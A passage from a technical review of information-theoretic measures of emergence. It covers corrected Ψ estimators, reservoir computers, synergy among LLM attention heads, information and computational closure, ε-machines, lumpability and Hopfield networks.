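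Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the overcounted information back in stages. If n parts all share some information about V's future, the sum includes it n times instead of once, so the first correction is

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information that all n parts share)

The second correction accounts for information shared by groups of n − 1 parts, and later ones cover progressively smaller groups, down to pairs. In the example with ten copies, the first two corrections leave Ψ unchanged because the two parity units don't hold the shared bit. The third covers groups of ten out of the twelve units and restores Ψ to 0.53. Later corrections soon require a lot of computation. With 500 parts, the second takes on the order of 500 redundancy calculations and the third about 125,000.

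Sas and colleagues tested the corrections on a simulated flock of ten birds, using its centre of mass as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled together so rigidly that Ψ was −1.39, and the first correction raised it to 0.66. The same correction raised Ψ from 0.63 to 0.78 when the birds avoided one another moderately, and from −0.01 to 0.98 in schools of ten real fish.

With every correction applied, the rigid flock scored higher than the moderately loose one, which had ranked first under the original measure. The corrections can therefore change which behaviour counts as most emergent, and can also turn negative scores positive.

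A positive corrected score is also weaker evidence than a positive Ψ, because the corrected versions depend on a rule for redundancy, which the original doesn't need. Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule. If ten unrelated on-off units each copy their own state forward and V is the list of all ten states, Ψ is 10 − 10 = 0. Under the minimum rule, however, the ten units share 1 bit, so the first correction adds 9 bits.

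### Reservoirs selected for accuracy or for Ψ

Reservoirs are recurrent networks, so they have a natural time step for calculating Ψ. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, studied reservoirs of 100 units wired according to a map of connections between 100 regions of the human cortex. Each reservoir learned to forecast a chaotic system, such as the Lorenz attractor. Training changed only the output weights. The reservoir then ran for 1,000 steps with its own forecasts as input. For Ψ, V was the forecast and the parts were the 100 units.

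An evolutionary algorithm adjusted settings of the reservoirs, such as properties of their wiring, over 3,000 generations. In all ten populations selected for low forecasting error, Ψ rose as the error fell. Selecting for high Ψ in ten more populations also reduced the error, apart from some brief spikes.

Tolle and colleagues then tried 4,000 random settings on six chaotic systems. For every system, the median probability that a forecast with a positive Ψ was also accurate was above 0.8. But accurate forecasts had a positive Ψ more often than not in only four of the six systems. These figures exclude about a tenth of the settings, which never produced an accurate forecast or never produced a positive Ψ. In the version published in *Patterns* in 2026, they add that selecting for Ψ on one system can improve forecasts of others.

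Accuracy and Ψ should be somewhat linked here, because both describe the same forecast. An accurate forecast of a smoothly changing system is easy to predict from its own last value, which raises the first term of Ψ. A forecast that has collapsed to a constant is inaccurate and has no information about its own future. But Tolle and colleagues also compared the trained output weights with shuffled versions, and conclude that the emergent dynamics contain information the task needs. The result on transfer between systems is also harder to explain by the shared forecast.

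### A trained bottleneck on an unchanging reservoir

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Hardik Rajpal and Dan Goodman placed a trained bottleneck, a narrow layer that all information must pass through, between a 500-unit reservoir and its output. The inputs came from systems with three variables, which the researchers randomly rotated into ten noisy ones. They trained the network to predict the next step of three chaotic systems, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three new systems, two chaotic and one periodic.

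The network learned its training data without the bottleneck, but it needed the bottleneck to handle the new rotations and the new systems. It did best when the bottleneck had ten units, as many as the input. Rajpal and Goodman used the three main directions of variation in the bottleneck's activity as V, and the 500 reservoir units as the parts.

Prediction error fell throughout training, but Ψ fell at first and then rose. Rajpal and Goodman connect the turning point with grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Their later experiments on the same design show no such delay. The error on new rotations and new systems fell steadily from the start, along with the training error.

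Training never alters the reservoir, and the bottleneck sends nothing back to it, so a given input produces the same activity in the 500 units before and after training. The amount of synergy among those units cannot change either. The rise in Ψ therefore shows only that training found a different macro variable, meaning a different summary of the same activity for the bottleneck to extract.

To relate Ψ to generalization, Rajpal and Goodman separated its two terms and adjusted for differences in how predictable the systems were. Networks whose V better predicted its own future had lower prediction error. The units' summed information about V's future was also associated with lower error when considered alone, and with higher error only after controlling for V's self-prediction. These results are consistent with their view that a good representation is both predictable and widely distributed,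 but the support for wide distribution depends on the adjustment.

Ψ was also higher on harder tasks, where prediction error was higher too, so a higher Ψ does not indicate better accuracy across tasks of different difficulty. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network needs an emergent representation to generalize.

### Controls for the rise in Ψ

Rajpal and Goodman's follow-up, *Invariance before structure*, is better controlled. It reports 20 replicate ensembles, each using one random reservoir under 100 combinations of settings, such as how strongly the input drives the units. Within an ensemble, every combination is trained from the same four starting points. This time the Ψ score includes a correction for information shared by pairs of units.

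Ψ was still negative throughout, as Rajpal and Goodman expected with 500 units. It reached its lowest point by about epoch 10 and had made half of its recovery by about epoch 40. In the control runs, the network trained on a target with its time steps shuffled or on one taken from a different sequence. Ψ fell in these runs too but didn't recover. So the early fall happens whatever the network learns, while the recovery requires a target with the right order in time.

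By the end of training, networks with the true target had gained about 115 nats (166 bits) more than the controls. V has only three numbers, so better self-prediction can hardly explain most of this difference. Even if each number had a correlation of 0.9999 with its next value, the three together would contribute only about 13 nats. Most of the difference probably comes from the subtracted part of the score, where an average change of 0.23 nats per unit across 500 units would be enough. Because the score still overcounts the information that larger groups of units share, its size is a poor measure of how emergent the representation is.

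The same experiments measured how far the representation depends on the particular reservoir beneath it:

Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the representation) / (information about the settings in the units' activity)

If Λ is 1, the representation doesn't reveal the reservoir's settings. To calculate Λ, Rajpal and Goodman summarize the representation by how much it reveals about the true state of the system being predicted. Λ rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training and was halfway through that rise by about epoch 8, some 32 epochs before Ψ was halfway through its recovery. They conclude that the network first becomes insensitive to the details of its reservoir and then learns the structure of the task. The order was consistent across replicates, but the size of the gap depends partly on how they timed it, since they measured the rise in Λ from epoch 0, while the recovery of Ψ can't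 begin before Ψ reaches its minimum.

With the wrong targets, Λ still rose to about 0.85. Some of this insensitivity therefore comes from fitting any target at all.

The inputs also make it harder to interpret either study causally. The reservoir receives a new input at every step, and successive inputs resemble one another. A layer that only relayed its input would therefore have a V that predicts itself well, even if the network's own dynamics contributed nothing. The control runs show that training affects which V the bottleneck extracts, but they don't separate the effect of similar inputs from that of the reservoir's own memory. Tolle and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their reservoirs run on their own forecasts. Ruling it out in Rajpal and Goodman's design would require setting the reservoir's state independently of the input and checking whether V's next value changed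 accordingly.

### Synergy between attention heads

Large language models have far too many units for a full decomposition, so Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) analysed larger parts in pairs in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. In most of the models, the parts were attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they were experts, sub-networks that the model selects from for each token.

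The models wrote 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. At each token, the researchers recorded the overall size of each head's output as a single number. For every pair of heads, they estimated persistent redundancy, which is information that both heads carry at one token and still carry at the next, and persistent synergy, which is information that only the two heads together carry, at both tokens. The researchers then averaged each quantity over each head's pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

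The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late ones. This pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and among the experts in DeepSeek, but not in networks with random weights. It developed gradually in Pythia-1B, a model with saved copies from many stages of training.

Ranks only compare heads within one model, so they don't show that synergy exceeds redundancy anywhere. But in a random network the highest-ranked heads did not gather in the middle layers as they do in a trained one, so training does produce this arrangement.

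Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues went on to intervene on the heads:

| Intervention | Heads affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switching heads off one after another | Most synergistic first, against five random orders | Next-token probabilities changed more when the synergistic heads went first |
| Adding noise to heads' weights | The most synergistic 25%, against redundant or random heads | Accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell most for synergistic heads and least for redundant ones |
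| Reinforcement learning on MATH | The most synergistic 50%, against random heads | Synergistic heads better, Hedges' g about 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | The most synergistic 50%, against the most redundant 50% | Synergistic heads better, Hedges' g about 5.0 |
| Training on worked solutions | The same three choices of heads | No significant difference |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Each group here is five runs with the same choice of heads, so a value of 5.0 means the two groups were far apart compared with the variation between repeats. It doesn't measure how many more problems the model solved. The reinforcement learning results also come from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 billion parameters.

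These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but those heads may matter because of their position rather than their synergy, since the highest-ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers. The random heads used for comparison came from the whole model. Using low-ranked heads from the same layers as the high-ranked ones would better separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

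The synergy estimate is also open to question. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that the study used the minimum rule. When applied at both time steps, this rule assigns 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy to two unrelated units that each copy their own state forward. A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic just because its activity is steady and unlike that of other heads. Researchers could check for this by shifting one head's recording in time relative to another's. The shift would preserve each head's steadiness but break any real connection between them, so any synergy that remained would be an artefact.

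Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. They measure the size of a head's output but ignore its direction, which carries much of the content, and they leave out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters.

### From synergy to a named macro variable

In their position paper *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Christoph Riedl and Fernando Rosas want researchers to test for synergy instead of calling any surprising ability emergent. They accept that the theory leaves open what counts as a part, which target to use, how long a time step is and how to measure redundancy, and they ask researchers to justify these choices and test alternatives.

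Researchers have also applied Ψ to groups of ten language-model agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden total, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. Ψ for the group's error was significantly above zero. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, which depended on having both.

They predict that grokking is an abrupt shift from redundancy to synergy. The reservoir experiments can't test this prediction because the reservoir's units never change. Testing it would require a network whose units learn and a task with a clear delay between memorizing and generalizing.

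Riedl and Rosas point out that the evidence for attention heads covers only pairs. Three heads could jointly compute a parity that no two of them reveal, and pairwise scores would not detect it. More importantly, pairwise scores don't identify a macro variable. By the theorem of Rosas and colleagues, real synergy between heads would guarantee that some emergent variable exists, but an engineer would still have to find it to know what the middle layers compute.

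McSharry and colleagues search for V by training one network to compute a candidate from the system's present state, while other networks estimate how much information V and each separate part carry about V's next value. The first network then adjusts V to increase Ψ. This can inflate the estimate of Ψ if the parts still carry information about V's next value that the estimators fail to detect. They therefore give the estimators extra training, and at the end they freeze V and estimate everything again.

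McSharry and colleagues' main test used strings of random bits with two persistent features. The last bit and the parity of all the other bits each stayed the same from one step to the next with probability 0.99. Each feature carries 0.92 bits about its own future, but only the parity is emergent, because the last bit is a single part of the string. The network trained on Ψ learned the parity and recovered the correct score. When they removed the penalty for information in single parts and trained for prediction alone, the network learned the last bit and missed the parity.

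They then trained a second network to find an emergent variable independent of the first. It found the exclusive-or of the parity and the last bit, which they had not planned. This combination stays the same about 98% of the time and cannot be determined from any single bit.

A harder test used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A small pattern called a glider crosses the grid while cycling through four shapes. A decoder could identify the glider's current shape from the learned variable 53% of the time, compared with 35% after training for prediction alone and 25% by chance. It couldn't locate the glider at all.

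McSharry and colleagues also applied the method to brain recordings, but not to the activity of another artificial network. With attention heads as the parts, it could find a candidate for the collective variable V that the pairwise scores don't identify. Researchers would then have to intervene on V. Switching off a head, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did, may disturb many collective variables at once. A more precise experiment would change several heads together to set V to a chosen value, repeat this with different combinations of heads that give the same value, and check whether V's next value is the same each time.

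## Information closure and computational closure

An experimenter who sets V to one value through several combinations of heads, and compares what V does next, is checking whether micro detail matters to someone who already knows the macro value. Information closure is the exact form of that requirement. Write X≤t for the microstates up to time t, Z≤t for the macrostates up to time t, and Z₊ for the next L macrostates. A macro level is informationally closed if, for every L,

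I(X≤t; Z₊ | Z≤t) = 0

The left side is the number of bits that the micro past adds about the macro future for someone who already knows the macro past. Because anyone with the micro past can work out the macro past, it is also a simple difference:

I(X≤t; Z₊ | Z≤t) = I(X≤t; Z₊) − I(Z≤t; Z₊)

By the data processing inequality, this difference is never negative, so the macro level can't be more informative than the micro level. When the macro level is closed, the two are equally informative about the same outcome on the same trials. Aaronson's objection to effective information doesn't apply because this comparison doesn't require a separate intervention distribution for each level.

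The definition allows predictions to use the entire history of macrostates, so even the grouping {1, 2} and {3, 4} of the noisy four-state system is closed. The present macrostate alone predicts worse than the microstate does, but after five consecutive {3, 4} macrostates, state 4 is about 99% likely, and an unlimited history predicts as well as the microstate.

### Where the condition came from

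Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced information closure in 2006 to measure how independent an organism is of its environment, according to *Software in the natural world* by Rosas and colleagues. Later authors applied it to levels of description. In 2014, Oliver Pfante and colleagues compared it with other ways of identifying levels in memoryless systems. In 2020, Chang, Biehl and colleagues used it in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* to ask which scale of brain activity is available to awareness.

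Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, gave the condition another name and a measure of how far a system departs from it:

T = H(Zₜ₊₁ | Z≤t) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | X≤t)

T is the transfer entropy from the micro level to the macro level, which measures how much adding the micro past reduces uncertainty about the next macrostate. It covers only one step ahead, but if it is zero at every step, the micro past also adds no information about longer sequences of future macrostates. Relabelling or rescaling the variables does not change T, but it can change the score that Zhang and Liu use to compare levels.

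Barnett and Seth give the example of a galaxy, whose total momentum stays constant and whose average position moves steadily in a straight line. An astronomer can therefore predict both without tracking individual stars. Barnett and Seth expect an arbitrary summary of the stars to almost always fail the test. They also prove that if Z is independent of X, and a coarser variable is independent of Z, then the coarser variable is independent of X. Closed levels can therefore nest inside one another.

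### A gas in two chambers

The Ehrenfest model, a standard example from statistical mechanics, shows closure in a system that never settles into a fixed state. A container with two connected chambers holds n molecules. At each step, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays where it is. The microstate lists the chamber of every molecule. The macrostate z is the number of molecules in the left chamber.

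The count falls by one if the chosen molecule is on the left and moves, which has probability qz/n. It rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n and stays the same with probability 1 − q. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are on the left. For example, with four molecules, three of them on the left, and q = 1/2, the count falls with probability 3/8 and rises with probability 1/8 in all four possible arrangements. Once the current count is known, the micro past doesn't help predict the next count, so the count is closed.

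Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, points out that the gas has intermediate closed levels too. An observer can divide the molecules into blocks and count each block separately. For four molecules and q = 1/2, with every microstate equally likely, the levels compare as follows:

| Description | States | Bits about its own next state |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of each molecule | 16 | 2 |
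| Count in each of two pairs | 9 | 1.25 |
| Total count | 5 | 0.64 |
| Whether the total is odd or even | 2 | 0 |

All four levels are closed. Rosas calls the total count the coarsest closed level, but it is the coarsest only among levels obtained by treating molecules as interchangeable. The count's parity, odd or even, is coarser and also closed, because it changes with probability q at every step, whatever the microstate.

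Working at a closed level can require far less computation. Forty molecules have about a trillion microstates but only 41 possible counts. Rosas considers an observer who receives noisy readings of each molecule's position and keeps a probability for every possible state. Updating those probabilities once would take about fourteen days on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. Updating probabilities for the count alone would take a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). In this example, though, the faster method loses some information about the count, because it uses only the total of the noisy readings and not the individual ones.

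Modellers of refugee movements use closure in the same way. Under certain conditions, the numbers of people at each location are closed, so modellers can simulate those numbers directly instead of following each person.

### Closed levels with nothing in them

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the test. With q = 1/2, the odd-or-even variable is a series of fair coin flips. Neither the macro past nor the micro past helps predict the next flip, so the difference in how much they help is zero and the level passes. Any source of fresh noise inside a larger system also passes, as does a constant. Barnett and Seth warn that an independent process need not predict itself well, or even at all.

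One remedy is to require both closure and predictive information, which would exclude the coin flips and the constant. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, credit this stricter condition to Bertschinger and colleagues. Chang and colleagues base their theory of consciousness on it.

Rosas and colleagues instead see the problem as a sign that information measures alone reveal too little about the mechanism that produces the data. They therefore compare predictive models of the two levels, state by state.

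### The smallest model that predicts a process

The starting point is computational mechanics, a field that James Crutchfield and colleagues developed. Two pasts of a process are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, so predicting the process doesn't require telling them apart. A causal state is a set of pasts that are equivalent in this sense. The ε-machine consists of the causal states and the probability of moving from each one to the next while producing a given output.

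For a memoryless process, two microstates belong to the same causal state exactly when their rows in the transition matrix are the same. In the noisy four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 have identical rows, so the ε-machine has two causal states.

When a process has memory, the current observation may not be enough to predict the next one. Suppose a system cycles through states a, b, c and d, and an observer sees A for the first two and B for the last two, which produces the repeating record AABB. An A can be followed by either A or B, but the last two letters determine all later ones. The ε-machine of the record therefore has four causal states, AA, AB, BB and BA. The cycle also has four states, so the observer loses no information by seeing only two letters, provided they remember the previous one.

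One might expect a coarser description to need a smaller model. It can need a much larger one. Rosas and colleagues describe a type of three-state system for which this happens, and these probabilities give an instance:

| Present state | Next: a | Next: b | Next: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

States a and b have the same transition probabilities, so the ε-machine of the full system has two causal states. If an observer sees A in state a and B in either b or c, a longer run of Bs makes it more likely that the system is in c, because c never leads directly to b. The probability that A comes next is 0.30 after one B, 0.24 after two and 0.22 after three, and continues to fall towards 0.20. Each run length is therefore a separate causal state, and a model of the two-letter record needs infinitely many of them. Grouping a with b instead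 would give only two causal states.

### The υ-machine and causal closure

A macro process has a second model, which Rosas and colleagues call the υ-machine. It predicts the same macro future, but from the micro past. Two micro pasts belong to the same state of the υ-machine if they give the same probabilities for every possible macro future, even if they lead to different micro futures.

There are now three machines to keep apart:

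| Machine | Predicts | From |
|---|---|---|
| ε-machine of the micro process | the micro future | the micro past |
| ε-machine of the macro process | the macro future | the macro past |
| υ-machine of the macro process | the macro future | the micro past |

For the gas of four molecules with q = 1/2, the micro ε-machine has sixteen states, because every arrangement has its own row. The υ-machine of the count has five, because arrangements with the same count give the same predictions about later counts. The ε-machine of the count also has five states, which match the υ-machine's states one to one.

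Rosas and colleagues call that match causal closure. When it holds, every distinction in the micro past that affects the macro future can be recovered from the macro past. They compare a macro level to software in this sense.

Their first theorem proves that causal closure and information closure are equivalent for any coarse-graining of present or past states, although causal closure sounds more demanding because it compares the structure of two models rather than two amounts of information. The υ-machine keeps all the information that the micro past has about the macro future, and the macro ε-machine keeps all that the macro past has. If the two amounts are equal, the ε-machine's states predict the macro future as well as the υ-machine's. The υ-machine is the coarsest model of the micro past that predicts this well, so each of its states must be a group of one or more of the ε-machine's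 states. The υ-machine's states can therefore be read from the macro past. Since the ε-machine is already the coarsest optimal model of the macro past, each group must contain only one state, and the two machines match.

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that Pfante and colleagues' results already implied this equivalence for memoryless systems with groupings of the present state. The theorem also means that calling closure "causal" adds no further test. A stream of coin flips is causally closed, so it would count as software if causal closure were enough. Rosas and colleagues call causal closure necessary for software-like behaviour and explore what follows from treating it as sufficient.

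### Computational closure

A macro process is computationally closed if every causal state in the micro process's ε-machine belongs to exactly one causal state in the macro process's ε-machine. A researcher then gets the same model whether they simplify the data and build an ε-machine from the result, or build the ε-machine of the full data and simplify that.

An ε-machine can also be treated as an automaton, a device that changes state in response to a sequence of symbols. The present causal state and the next output determine the next causal state. Suppose an automaton has several groups of states. The symbols *a* and *b* move it around within a group, while *c* always moves it to the next group. Someone who learns only whether each symbol was *c* can still keep track of the group. If *a* sometimes moved it to another group too, they would lose track. Computational closure requires the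 simplified symbols (here, *c* or not *c*) to be enough to update the simplified states (here, the groups).

The three-state system in the table above fails this test when b and c look the same, because the macro process then has infinitely many causal states, and these cannot be groupings of only two micro causal states.

Rosas and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a causally closed macro process is also computationally closed if each macrostate depends only on the present microstate. Any two micro pasts that give the same micro future must then give the same macro future, so the states of the υ-machine are always groups of micro causal states. When the macro process is causally closed, its ε-machine matches the υ-machine, so the states of the ε-machine are also groups of micro causal states.

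The condition on the present microstate is necessary. Suppose the macro variable records the state of a memoryless system one step earlier. Its values so far predict its future as well as the microstates up to that earlier step do, but the present microstate is the macro variable's next value.

The macro variable is therefore closed only if the system is deterministic, so this example, which Rosas and colleagues use, doesn't establish the point, but the following one does. The microstate is a fresh coin flip at each step, and the macro variable reports the last two flips. The macro variable is closed because its past contains every flip. But its next value will include the latest flip, so its ε-machine needs two states, while the coin's ε-machine has only one.

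### Computationally closed but not self-contained

The converse of the second theorem is false. Rosas and colleagues show this with a four-state system adapted from Pfante and colleagues. From state 1 or 3, the system moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. From state 2 or 4, it moves to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. The macrostates are A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}, and all four microstates are equally likely at the start.

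Someone who sees an A knows that the system is in state 1 or 2 but can't tell which from the earlier letters. State 1 leads to A and state 2 leads to B, so the next letter is equally likely to be A or B. The same is true after a B. The macro record is therefore a series of fair coin flips, and its ε-machine has a single state. Grouping all the micro causal states together produces that machine, so the macro process is computationally closed.

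However, the microstate fully determines the next letter. States 1 and 3 lead to A, and states 2 and 4 lead to B, so the υ-machine has two states. The micro past provides 1 bit of information about the next letter and the macro past provides none, which is the largest possible failure of information closure for a variable with two values.

Any macro process whose past gives no information about its future passes the test of computational closure in this way, however well it can be predicted from the micro level. A report of computational closure therefore means little without a separate check for information closure.

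### Lumpability

The third theorem connects closure with lumpability, an older idea from the study of memoryless processes. A grouping is strongly lumpable if the grouped process is memoryless, with the same transition probabilities, for every starting distribution. There is a simple test. For any two states i and k in the same group, and for every group B,

Σ P(j | i) = Σ P(j | k), summing over every j in B

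The gas passes, since arrangements with equal counts have equal chances of moving to each other count. Eberhardt and Lee's three-state example fails.

Weak lumpability requires the grouped process to be memoryless for at least one starting distribution. The four-state system that produces coin flips is weakly but not strongly lumpable. If the system starts in state 1 nine times as often as in state 2, an initial A leads to another A with probability 0.9, not 0.5.

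Many processes have memory, but the sequence of their causal states never does. Rosas and colleagues therefore apply lumpability to the causal states:

- A weakly lumpable grouping of the micro causal states gives a computationally closed process, and every computationally closed process corresponds to such a grouping.
- A strongly lumpable grouping gives an informationally closed process, and every informationally closed grouping of present microstates corresponds to one. This part requires that the system can get from any causal state to any other and that its returns do not follow a fixed period.

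Information closure is therefore more robust than computational closure. It depends mainly on the transition probabilities between causal states, whereas a small change in how often those states occur can destroy computational closure. The theorem is also useful in practice because algorithms already exist for finding lumpable groupings, including approximate ones for noisy data.

### Four kinds of closed level

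The closed levels of a system form a lattice ordered by coarseness, in which some pairs of levels can't be ranked. The full microstate is the finest level and a constant is the coarsest. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a walker on a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, where links within a community are much stronger than links between communities. The walker's community is a closed level, and so is the size of that community, so the 80 nodes reduce first to five macrostates and then to two.

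This ordering can exaggerate how much is going on. If a system contains two exact copies of one process, each copy is a separate closed level. Rosas and colleagues prefer to order the ε-machines, because levels with the same ε-machine count as one. They distinguish four cases, according to whether the macro machine has more than one state and whether it is the same as the micro machine:

| Macro ε-machine | Different from the micro machine | Same as the micro machine |
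|---|---|---|
| More than one state | Count of molecules in the gas | Two-letter record of the four-state cycle |
| One state | Noise inside a larger system | Any summary of the latest flip in a series of coin flips |

Two cellular automata show the difference between the rows. Each is a ring of cells that are either on or off and all update together. Under rule 150, a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of the three cells consisting of itself and its two neighbours are on now. Under rule 60, a cell is on at the next step if either it or its left-hand neighbour, but not both, is on now. The macro variable is parity, meaning whether the number of cells that are on is odd or even.

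Suppose a ring has five cells and only the last is on. Rule 150 turns 00001 into 10011, which has three cells on, while rule 60 turns it into 10001, which has two. In rule 150, each cell that is on contributes to three cells of the next state, and since three is odd, the parity of the number of cells that are on never changes. In rule 60, each contributes to two, so that number is always even after the first step.

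Parity is constant over time and closed in both systems, but its ε-machines differ. Under rule 150, a run can have either parity, and the past shows which, so the ε-machine has two states and stores 1 of the 5 bits that the whole ring carries from step to step. Under rule 60, every run has even parity after the first step, so the ε-machine has one state and stores nothing, although the ring still carries 4 bits. These figures depend on the size of the ring. With three cells, rule 150 leaves only 000 and 111 after one step, so parity has the same ε-machine as the whole ring.

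Hoel's simplest examples of causal emergence also fit in this table. In his block system, the four states in each group have identical rows in the transition matrix, so the micro ε-machine already has just two causal states and is the same as the macro machine. Grouping the states triples the causal primitives score, but computationally it is a more compact description of the same process.

Hoel objects that checking for closure doesn't measure what a macro level contributes. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* likewise treats causal states as one kind of coarse-graining and notes that finding them doesn't guarantee emergence as it defines the term. McKenzie gives closure the more modest role of marking a well-defined level.

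### Predicting forwards and backwards

Closure concerns only the future. *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction* (Rosas, 2026), the published version of the work on the gas, adds that working out past macrostates may still require micro-level detail.

For example, suppose a system has three states, a, b and c. State c always leads to a, while a and b each lead to b or c with equal probability. Grouping a with b gives a closed level, since the system moves from the pair to c half the time from either state. But the system reaches a only from c, and reaches b only from within the pair. Someone who knows the exact state therefore knows whether the system was just in c or in the pair, while someone who knows only that it is now in the pair has to guess between these two equally likely answers.

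Rosas proposes symmetry as a way to get closure both forwards and backwards in time. If relabelling the microstates leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, then grouping the states that the relabelling exchanges gives a closed level. This level is also closed backwards in time if the probability of each microstate is constant. Swapping molecules in the gas is a relabelling of this kind, and restricting the swaps to blocks produces the intermediate levels. Symmetry is not necessary for closure. The pair in the three-state system is closed even though exchanging a and b changes the transition probabilities.

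### When closure supports intervention

Rosas and colleagues assume that the microstates are discrete and that the statistics of the process do not change over time, and they leave other cases to future work. They also limit what "causal" means, because their machines are built from predictions, which can be used to work out the effect of an intervention only if the micro description includes everything relevant. In the earlier example where a hidden unit C drives both A and B, a machine built from records of A and B would use A to predict B, although setting A has no effect on B. For partly observed systems, they advise reading causal states as the best available guess about causes.

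For the gas, which is fully observed, closure means that an experimenter who sets the count has as much control over later counts as anyone could, and does not need to choose which molecules to move. For any strongly lumpable grouping, this answers Eberhardt and Lee's worry about ambiguous macro interventions.

An intervention on a macrostate can be ambiguous even when the grouping is causally closed. The grouping {1, 2} and {3, 4} of the noisy four-state system is causally closed, yet an instruction to set the system to {3, 4} now is still ambiguous. To remove the ambiguity, the experimenter would have to control the macro history, for instance by arranging a visit to {1, 2} first, which rules out state 4. Anyone who wants to intervene on a present macrostate should therefore test for strong lumpability directly.

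Recorded data can also make a level look closed when it isn't, because the condition covers only states that occur. If one state in a group never appears in the recordings, the test cannot detect that it behaves differently from the others, and an intervention that puts the system in that state may have unexpected effects.

Estimating the ε-machine is the main obstacle for large systems, because the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length and the machine may have very many causal states. Rosas and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their examples, including a Hopfield network, by deriving closure from known transition rules.

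## Closed levels in neural networks

The neural network that Rosas and colleagues analyse is the Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might store and recall memories. It has n neurons, each on (+1) or off (−1), and it stores m patterns, each of which gives a value for every neuron. If pₖᵢ is the value of neuron i in pattern k, the weight between neurons i and j is

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ pₖᵢ pₖⱼ

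Neurons that usually match in the stored patterns push each other towards the same state. At each step, neuron j receives the input hⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ and turns on with probability (1 + tanh βhⱼ)/2, where a larger β means less randomness. A network that starts close to a stored pattern tends to move to it, which is how it recalls a memory.

The macro variable is the list of overlaps between the present state and each stored pattern:

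Zₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ pₖᵢ xᵢ

An overlap is 1 if the state equals the pattern, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Substituting the weights into the formula for a neuron's input gives

hⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ = Σₖ pₖⱼ Zₖ

Every neuron's input therefore depends on the present state only through the overlaps. Two states with the same overlaps have identical rows in the transition matrix, so the grouping of states by their overlaps is strongly lumpable, and the overlaps are informationally and computationally closed.

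For example, suppose four neurons store the patterns (+, +, +, +) and (+, +, −, −). The states (+, −, +, +) and (−, +, +, +) both have overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 with the two patterns. In either state, neurons 1 and 2 receive an input of 0 and neurons 3 and 4 receive an input of 1. With β = 1, the first two turn on with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.88. The network's sixteen states have only nine different pairs of overlaps.

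The formula for the weights connects each neuron to itself with weight m/n, but many versions of the Hopfield network leave these connections out. A neuron's input then depends on its own state as well as on the overlaps, and with three or more patterns the overlaps may no longer be exactly closed. The discrepancy is small if the network has many more neurons than patterns.

### Do the neurons compute anything else?

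Rosas and colleagues conclude that memory retrieval processes information independently of the individual neurons. They don't say which of their four kinds of closed level the overlaps belong to, but the answer follows from the equations.

States with the same overlaps belong to the same causal state of the micro process. To see whether states with different overlaps can also share a causal state, write Δ for the difference between two states in any quantity. The formulas above imply

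Σⱼ Δxⱼ Δhⱼ = n Σₖ (ΔZₖ)²

If any overlap differs, the right side is positive, so at least one neuron receives a different input and has a different probability of turning on. The causal states of the full network are therefore exactly the values of the overlaps. A similar identity covers the macro process:

n Σₖ ΔZₖ Δ(expected next Zₖ) = Σⱼ Δhⱼ Δ(tanh βhⱼ)

Because tanh always increases, the right side is again positive whenever the overlaps differ. Different overlaps therefore give different expected overlaps at the next step, so the macro ε-machine can't merge them either. Both machines have one causal state for each value of the overlaps, nine in the example. The Hopfield network is therefore in the class where the macro and micro machines are the same.

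The present state also carries the same number of bits about the next state at both levels. With the tanh formula, all states with the same overlaps are equally likely at the next step, so the exact arrangement of the neurons adds no information. In the four-neuron example, both levels carry 0.82 bits when all sixteen present states are equally likely.

The individual molecules in the gas have dynamics that the total count ignores, whereas everything a Hopfield network does next, including retrieval, depends on the arrangement of its neurons only through the overlaps. The overlaps are therefore a shorter description of the whole computation. This description is still valuable, since five meaningful numbers can replace a thousand neurons, but the comparison with software running on hardware that also does other things fits the gas better.

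### Stored memories as redundancy

In an earlier paper, *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, Balduzzi (2011) analysed Hopfield networks and reached a less favourable verdict on stored memories. The paper uses a version of effective information that measures how far a particular output narrows down the inputs that could have caused it. "Excess information" is this quantity for the whole system minus the same quantity for its parts, with the system divided at its weakest link.

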